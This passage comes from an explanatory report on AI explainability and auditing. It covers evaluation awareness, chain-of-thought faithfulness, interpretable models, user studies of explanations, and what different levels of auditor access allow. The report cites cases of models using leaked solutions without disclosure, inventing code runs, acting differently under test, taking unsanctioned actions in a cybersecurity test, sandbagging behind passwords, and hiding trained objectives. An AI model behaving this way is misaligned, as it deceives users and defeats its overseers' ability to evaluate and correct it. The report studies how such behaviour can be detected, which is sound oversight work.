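Another Anthropic test left the solutions to coding tasks where the model could find them. Anthropic reports that 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and the figure covers only the final message to the user. The reasoning text may have mentioned the source more often, so the figure doesn't measure how often chains of thought are unfaithful.

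A model's written reasoning may also come after its decision. Anthropic used an NLA on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. In some, an early version of Mythos 5.1 discussed at length whether to take a harmful action, although its activations suggested that it had already decided. In another, the model wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about two game strategies, although it had no means of running code. The NLA's output described the passage as invented. The transcript was enough to confirm this, since it contained no runs, but the NLA added evidence that the model had represented the claim as false while writing it. Because Anthropic chose these transcripts for their suspicious behaviour, they cannot show how common either pattern is.

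A developer can use a model's chain of thought to catch problems, but an auditor should not treat a harmless chain of thought as proof that there are no problems.

### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently. Researchers call this awareness verbalized if the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalized if only the model's activations indicate it. For an auditor, evaluation awareness may be the most important thing internal methods can measure, because it affects how far the results of other tests apply to normal use.

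Apollo Research cites two results from Anthropic to support its demand for deeper access. In the first, the model showed awareness of being tested without saying so in 6.5% of cases, and said so in 0.8%. In the second, NLA descriptions contained signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. The two results come from different models and tests, and their percentages are measured over different units.

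| Model | Material | Unit | Signs in activations | Signs in the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Automated behavioural audits | One turn | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Coding work inside Anthropic | One turn | About 0.3% | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Test for destructive actions while coding | One transcript | 16% | None |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | One transcript | 26% | At most 5% |

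The first row differs slightly from Apollo's figures because 0.3% of turns showed both kinds of sign, and Apollo's 6.5% and 0.8% include only turns that showed one. Anthropic had first removed audits that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer to a single token at the start of each of the model's turns. Another 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify, more than all the clear cases combined. Signs of unverbalized awareness were much more common per conversation than per turn, since they were absent from only 71.3% of conversations.

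The 16% figure comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which summarizes a paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that identifies the model as Opus 4.6. They read 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If the readings were independent, an average of one such description per 290 or so tokens would produce 16%. The 6.5% for Mythos Preview is based on one reading per turn, so the two figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was the more aware model.

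The comparison with normal use is more convincing, because signs of awareness appeared in less than 1% of the sampled conversations on Anthropic's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measurement in the expected direction, and that making test prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. They still do not consider the measurement calibrated, so a result of 16% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 16% of the time. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, probably because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage.

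A developer may know that its model recognises tests without knowing how the model would act if it didn't. Anthropic used steering to suppress three directions related to awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer intends, increased moderately in its automated audits. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were small. The rate of misaligned behaviour was still lower than that of Opus 4.6 without steering. These results are reassuring for that early version if the steering removed most of its awareness of being tested, but that is hard to verify.

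Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that internal signs of evaluation awareness were tied to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A quick outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that the effect can be large. It put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the situation was part of a benchmark. With that line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment covers a single situation and its author calls it very tentative, but it required only black-box access, so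 outsiders could repeat it on a larger scale.

### Use outside AI companies

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Anthropic also supplied the verbalizers and many of the automated graders, so the checks are less independent than one would expect from their number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but not Anthropic's results on its closed models.

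Banks are beginning to take an interest in mechanistic interpretability. In the Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts from Barclays discuss their method for using it to monitor AI. The method may still be a research project, so the podcast is not evidence that a bank relies on it to control its models. A bank that wanted to use such monitoring would probably have to run an open model on its own computers to obtain the activations.

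### What a developer can now state

Claims about particular outputs are the easiest to support. Anthropic can say that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the rigged tool, and that its answer relied more on that result than on the tool's, because two methods agree and the transcript is consistent with both. If the only evidence were a single NLA description, the claim would be a hypothesis that still needed testing.

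A developer can also support comparisons and limited causal claims. For example, it can state that one test produces more signs of awareness than another, or that suppressing a particular direction raised misaligned behaviour by a measured amount in a given set of audits. Such statements should name the model version, because Anthropic ran its steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview and its NLA analysis on an early version of Mythos 5.1.

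Looking inside a model does not give a developer enough evidence to claim that it has no hidden goals. A dictionary of features can lack the relevant one, a verbalizer can miss it, and no one can read every token. When Anthropic deliberately trained a hidden objective into a model, auditing agents that had an NLA but no access to the training data usually failed to identify it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is "very unlikely", based on the company's experience with earlier models, its training processes and its alignment tests. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An auditor can examine this judgement about risk and the evidence for it, but it does not explain how the model works.

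A model's behaviour can still overturn such a judgement. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test it conducted, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigated the model's conduct. Between the two reports, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

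No developer can yet support a full global explanation of a large language model. An attribution graph covers one completion, and an NLA description covers one activation, usually at one layer. Collecting more of them gives a larger sample, but the model may still behave differently on other inputs, a difficulty that Günther and colleagues proved for local explanations of simpler models. A developer that tells investors it "understands how its model makes decisions" should therefore have to say which decisions it examined, how it chose them, and how much of each one its explanation left out.

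## Is an explanation needed when a model's behaviour can be tested?

A developer that cannot explain its model can still test it, and testing is often a more direct way to answer the question than an explanation. An auditor can expose the lender's postcode rule by switching applicants' postcodes and running the model again. But this test works because the auditor knows what to look for and the effect is common. People disagree about how much testing can show beyond such cases, and about whether companies should use opaque models for important decisions at all.

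### Tested results and good records

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, distinguishes five things a company might explain about an AI decision: the process that people and software followed, the design of the model, the data, the main factors behind the decision (its rationale), and the model's inner workings. The firm argues that the inner workings are largely unknowable but seldom matter, because nobody expects the equivalent from people. A loan officer can give her main reasons for refusing a loan, but she can't say exactly how much her view of the economy counted or why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. US credit law requires only the specific reasons for the refusal.

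The comparison is fair, but Debevoise's mortgage example involves a conventional scoring model and a human underwriter. The firm also concedes that a language model's own account of why it gave an answer is almost certainly inaccurate. A lender that let a language model decide on loans could describe its process and data, but it could not rely on the model's stated reasons. It would have to look for the reasons by altering applications and checking whether the decisions changed.

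The philosopher Alex John London makes a stronger case from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Some treatments based on plausible explanations harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when causal knowledge is incomplete, evidence that something works deserves more trust than an explanation of why it should work. Insisting on a simpler but less accurate diagnostic model could lead to more deaths.

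London wants rigorous testing, with regulators restricting each medical system to the specific tasks for which studies have shown it to be accurate. Those studies should use data from varied settings and compare the system with usual care, and the checks should continue after deployment.

London discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Critics took this as proof that doctors need models they can understand. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care.

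The lender has a similar problem with its data. It only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, and everyone it approves has a high income. Its records could show excellent repayment without showing whether Ben, or anyone else on a low income, would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve some low-income applicants as a trial.

London's rule is harder to apply to the frontier developer than to its customers, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to validate. A customer that uses the model only to sort invoices can compare a few thousand results with the correct ones, keep records of later mistakes and reasonably do without an explanation.

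### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to opaque models and to post-hoc explanations of them. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the company could use it instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, as the lender's surrogate was about Ben, and the recipient may not know which ones.

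An explanation can also approximate a model's predictions using different variables. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so an accurate approximation can use race even if the original model does not.

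Many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls that advantage a myth for data in tables with meaningful inputs. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes that the organisers had asked for.

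Rudin's theoretical argument is that a limited amount of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If this set is large enough, it probably contains a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computation. CORELS, the software that produced the three rules, looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

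Rudin suggests two possible mandates. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The lender's auditors could use the weaker mandate immediately, because it would give them a figure to check.

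The case against an opaque model is strong for the lender, whose model uses few inputs, all of them meaningful. An interpretable model would make a postcode rule obvious, although working out whom the rule harms would still require data on applicants. The case is weaker for the frontier developer, because Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, with some from image classification, and nobody has an interpretable model that writes as well as a large language model. Even the stricter mandate would therefore let the developer sell its model, but it could stop the lender from using that model for decisions that a short formula makes equally well.

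### What tests miss

If an auditor runs n randomly chosen tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with that confidence that fewer than one case in 1,000 fails, which may be good enough for a lender. But if a frontier developer's model handles ten million conversations a day and one in a million ends in serious harm, that is ten harmful conversations a day. To rule out such a rate with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million clean tests that resembled real use, and a reliable way to check the result of each.

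Average scores can also hide a fault that appears only in certain conditions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) mentions a classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Rudin cites a neural network for medical X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Such a model can do well in tests and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanations, concedes that even one of these would have exposed the problem. The same point applies to the classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

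Another difficulty is that a language model may recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, whereas the lender's formula processes an auditor's application the same way as a customer's. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, and examining the model's internals cannot yet show how it would act outside a test. The frontier developer therefore has good reason not to rely on tests alone, but has no explanation good enough to make up for what they miss. It can make its tests more realistic and monitor the model in use.

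Some people are owed reasons however well a model performs on average. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a 2017 US case about an algorithm that scored teachers in Houston. The court held that the teachers could not exercise their right to due process without the equations, source code and assumptions needed to check their scores. In 2020, a court in The Hague objected to a Dutch government system for predicting social security fraud because people could not challenge its unexplained risk reports and the court could not verify whether it discriminated. Evidence of high accuracy would not have answered either complaint, because it does not show whether a particular teacher's score is wrong.

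Private companies have no general duty to give reasons, as Beaudouin and colleagues note, but specific laws can create one. US credit law entitles Ben to reasons, while someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer usually has no such right.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve people's working understanding of a model and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Recent experiments on other tasks give this claim limited support.

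In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone and saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Then they could change their decisions. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations such as Shapley values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or through one of three chat interfaces.

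| Explanations offered | Final accuracy | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat tailored to the participant's own criteria | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but every kind of explanation made people much more likely to give up a correct answer. The scripted chat also made them more likely to accept good advice (60% of the time, compared with 35% without explanations). Participants averaged 64.5%, so they would have done better by always following the AI's advice. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work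 for the similar idea that simplified local explanations can lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used the same public loan data with 288 participants. Some had no AI, some saw only its advice, and the rest also saw similar applicants, Shapley values, anchors or counterfactuals. The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications, although participants who saw its advice were told it was 83% accurate. Shapley values did not significantly improve decisions by the study's strict threshold. Counterfactuals also missed it in the planned analysis but showed a benefit in a later one, even though participants found them harder to understand than Shapley values. Counterfactuals are therefore worth testing again, but this result is not yet a reason to prefer them.

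These participants had little experience of lending, so professional underwriters might do better, though expertise does not guarantee it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations. Most of that loss may have come from the bias, which the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise.

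Explanations written by language models can also make wrong answers more convincing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

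Zhu and colleagues then ran larger tests with language models as judges. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without a justification, so someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores only 50%. Of the seven models they compared, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because the judges missed more of their errors. None of the seven is among today's best models, but the result suggests that better models may not produce explanations that are easier to check. Adding information from outside the justifications, such as the results of a fact-check or inconsistencies with the model's other attempts, helped, but rewording the justifications did not.

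People also seem to value evidence more than explanations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open the documents behind them. Some also received an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Every group rated the documents as the most useful source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no significant difference between the groups in how often they relied on wrong advice. Participants said they used the explanations somewhat more when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

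*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions became fairer when people saw a chart of how much each input supposedly contributed to the AI's bias. But the researchers had no access to the model and produced the charts with random numbers, so the improvement cannot have come from accurate information about the model. People may simply decide more carefully when reminded of bias.

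Most of these experiments tested people deciding one case at a time. A technical auditor who looks for a pattern across many explanations has a different task and more time, so the results do not show that explanations are useless in an audit. The results apply more directly to a loan officer who reviews the model's refusals, and perhaps to an investor who reads a fluent account of how a model works. Both would probably learn more from the underlying evidence.

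### Choosing a level of explanation

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that the right amount of explanation depends on the situation. Their method begins with four aspects of the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to work well or win its users' trust. The next step is to identify the available technical tools. The company then chooses a combination of global and local explanations whose benefits to society exceed their costs.

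They identify seven kinds of cost, which a company can rate as low, medium or high if it cannot estimate them in money. Lost accuracy can matter a great deal. Banks, for example, have cited the need for explanations as one reason for not adopting better AI systems against money laundering, and authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers.

Suppose the lender is choosing between its original formula and a neural network with post-hoc explanations. It might rate the costs like this:

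| Cost | Original formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the explanations | Low: the formula supplies the reasons | High: staff must choose a method and check its results |
| Less accurate predictions | Unknown until the lender compares the models | None: the explanations leave the predictions unchanged |
| Creating and storing logs | Low: inputs, score and model version | Medium: also the explanation and its settings |
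| Revealing trade secrets | Medium: a few detailed letters could expose the formula | Low: one letter reveals little |
| Conflict with security or other policies | Medium: applicants may learn what to misstate | Medium: the same risk |
| Less freedom in later decisions | Low: the lender already applies one rule to everyone | Medium: retraining may change the reasons it gives |
| Slower innovation | Low: there is little to recheck | Medium: each new version needs new checks |

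If the formula predicts repayment about as well as the network, the lender should keep the formula, as Rudin would recommend. If the network is clearly better, the lender could reasonably use it and pay for the explanations. Ben would still need a local explanation, and the auditor would need a global one. The global explanation should cover the model's purpose, training data and known weaknesses as well as its behaviour.

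The lender would also have to decide how long to keep its logs. Ben cannot contest a decision if the record is gone, but privacy laws often require companies to delete personal data soon after using it. Keeping the record until the deadline for complaints has passed would be a sensible compromise.

The method gives no rule for weighing a medium risk to trade secrets against a high risk of unfair refusals, so two careful assessors could disagree. It also cannot override the law, which requires the lender to give Ben reasons for its decision whatever the cost. The larger problem is that the lender pays for the explanations while applicants suffer from bad decisions, so a lender that does the ratings alone has an incentive to exaggerate its costs. For risky systems, Beaudouin and colleagues propose that the company defend its risk assessment before an independent body, which could demand changes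 and later audit whether the company made them.

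## How much access does an auditor need?

An independent auditor can examine only what the company gives it access to, and how much access it needs depends on the question. Many queries are usually enough to measure whether a lender approves men more often than women. Queries alone have often failed to reveal what a developer or its model was hiding. Deeper access has helped in some of those cases, but less consistently than its advocates suggest.

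### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches auditing techniques to kinds of access, and adds two categories to the usual black-, grey- and white-box access. With de facto white-box access, auditors can run any calculation on a model through the company's systems but cannot copy its parameters. Outside-the-box access gives auditors information beyond the model itself, such as training data, code and internal documents.

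| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search automatically for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Any calculation on the model, but no copy of it | Use gradients to find attacks, study the model's internals, train it further |
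| White-box | The model itself | All of the above, and copy the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, details of use | Check the data and methods, trace faults to their source, aim tests better |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four kinds. The imaginary lender could hand over all its loan records and still refuse to let an auditor query its model. The auditor would learn from the records that the lender lacks repayment data on low-income applicants, which queries would not reveal.

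Authors define the labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean logs, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and records of the tools the model used. Casper and colleagues would call most of that outside-the-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can search its logs and replay the conversations, and might discover that someone had corrupted the assistant's database. Only the model's developer can check for poisoned training data. A regulator with just the harmful outputs must experiment on a stand-in model and can draw only weak conclusions. An audit contract should list the items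 the auditor will receive, because "grey-box" is ambiguous.

According to a table in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), trusted outside auditors usually get grey-box access, while academics, campaigners and users get black-box access. Frontier developers have generally given less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only query the models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

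### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on the number of possible inputs. A language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try, so auditors test the ones they consider relevant. They may miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) or an unusual prompt that bypasses its safeguards. Auditors can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions they cannot rule out all failures with a finite number of queries.

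White-box access makes the search more efficient because the auditor can use gradients to find small input changes that push the output towards a failure. This works best on images. Text consists of separate tokens, so the auditor has to approximate, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also mention that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first developing them on an open model. An auditor who can only send queries can also use attacks developed this way.

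Being able to fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, may help an auditor more. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor with this access can therefore learn what the model could do for someone who steals it, or for a customer allowed to fine-tune it, even if it reliably refuses harmful requests in ordinary tests.

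A black-box auditor also cannot test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, and users may later find a way around the filter. A developer that knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to show why access to a model's internals is valuable. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Queries can only produce examples. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which side the user claimed to be on, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. The reasoning is sound, but few frontier models would pass this test, because a capable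 model given the statement "I am a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, whether or not it panders. The auditor would then have to compare answers anyway.

Outside-the-box access, which can include training data, records of past tests and earlier versions of the model, also helps auditors. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the company has already run can choose different ones, and an auditor with the model from before and after a safety fix can measure the fix's effect.

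*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum, which leaves open whether it is enough. The paper says that black-box access works on any kind of system, carries less risk than deeper access, and is guaranteed to produce results that match how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is too strong, because today's language models may recognise a test and behave differently, and a company might give the auditor answers from a different model than the one its customers use.

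### What auditors found when researchers hid something

Auditing games allow a fairer comparison of kinds of access, because the organisers know the right answer. One team trains a model to have a secret, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights (its parameters) and training data found it, while the team limited to an API, an interface for sending queries, did not.

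The game involved one model and four teams, and its results don't separate the effect of having access to the weights from that of having access to the training data. The training data may have mattered more, since Anthropic's automated auditors usually failed to identify a planted objective when they had a natural language autoencoder but no training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses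 at the hidden behaviour each time.

With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many pieces of raw text, which the target model continued without the usual chat format. A similar tool, which made the target write the user's side of the conversation, reached 53.2%. It exposed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users they invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

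Tools that read or altered activations did worse than these. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering the target towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads.

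The result partly reflects the agent, which never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper model. Skilled people might get more from activations, and a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges on its own. Still, the experiment suggests that giving an auditor more information does not guarantee better conclusions. Its definition of black-box access is also broad. A developer's public service may not let users have the model continue raw text or write the user's turn, so an auditor might have to ask for these functions.

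Hidden abilities are harder to detect than hidden habits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. If a model sandbags on a test of whether it could help build a weapon, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as using double negatives.

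The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. The probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagging model, but the quirks also triggered them. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

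An auditor may not need to know whether a model is sandbagging if a little training reveals what it can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training before capability tests, but they caution that it may reveal the hidden capabilities of password-locked models more easily than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, so it gives no reliable detection rates, but it suggests that permission to train a model can be more useful to an auditor than permission to inspect its internals.

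### What access, data and compute each contribute

The games compare a few combinations of access. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources separately: how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries they can make, and how much computation they can apply to the results.

Their simulated auditor is a small neural network that learns to audit from examples with known answers. For each combination of access ℓ, number of queries n and network size p, they trained the auditor with only those resources and scored it on cases it had not seen. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score they found for that combination. Combinations with the same P form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If extra access leaves P unchanged, the company could withhold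 it without harming the audit.

P is a lower bound, because a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. But the published contour charts show the best of 64 runs at each combination, picked by results on the test cases, so an auditor with a single attempt would probably do somewhat worse.

**Fairness gaps.** The auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups:

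gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with five inputs each, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that its size varied widely. The auditor saw between 4 and 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, it saw only yes-or-no predictions. At the next level it saw the raw score behind each prediction, and at higher levels the three hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output.

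For auditors of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by four to ten percentage points. A larger auditor reduced it by two to ten points, and deeper access to the model by only one to three. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. The main obstacle is sampling error. If the lender approves about half of each group, a simple comparison of approval rates across 100 applications, split evenly between the groups, has a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 10,000 applications, it falls to about one point. A lender would therefore help its auditor more by allowing more queries than by offering a look at the model's internals.

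**Manipulated responses.** Suppose an auditor sends the lender Ben's application with the favoured postcode. The model approves it, but a lender that wants to hide its postcode rule could reply "refused", which is the model's answer for Ben's real address. Goyal and colleagues simulated this fraud with 1,500 small models. Each false response was the model's real response to a similar case, chosen so that the decision changed but the model's confidence stayed about the same.

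The detection measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. If two manipulated responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the manipulated response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect detection gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

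An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Either answer was plausible, so the auditor had nothing to detect. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but more computation rarely helped.

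Access was therefore decisive, but even with these gains the average was only about 0.69, which would leave many manipulated responses undetected. The simulated company also handed over genuine activations for the case it had substituted, and a more determined company might fake those too. A cryptographic proof of each answer would address the same fraud without giving the auditor access to the model.

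For the last task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive, and then had to say whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

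| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor 25 times as large gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Results differed greatly between models. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, and Mistral was the only model whose deeper layers kept improving the result. A rule that requires the right amount of access for one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

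Such a detector would not be safe to rely on by itself, even with high scores. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 lies and raise 4,995 false alarms.

A bigger problem was that the auditor did much worse on kinds of lie it had not been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, or denying something it had previously said about itself. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so the auditor would rank an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about one time in three. For lies in which the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, detection was no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More transcripts usually made detection slightly worse,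 and for some kinds of lie so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditor had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason.

An auditor of a frontier model would usually face the harder task of detecting a kind of deception that nobody has discovered yet, and so without labelled examples of it. Examples of many different kinds of lie would then probably help more than activations from another twenty layers.

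The study used small artificial models in two tasks and benchmark data in the third. It also tested no access beyond activations, so its finding of diminishing returns does not apply to weights, fine-tuning, training data or staff interviews.

### What an audit of one model leaves out

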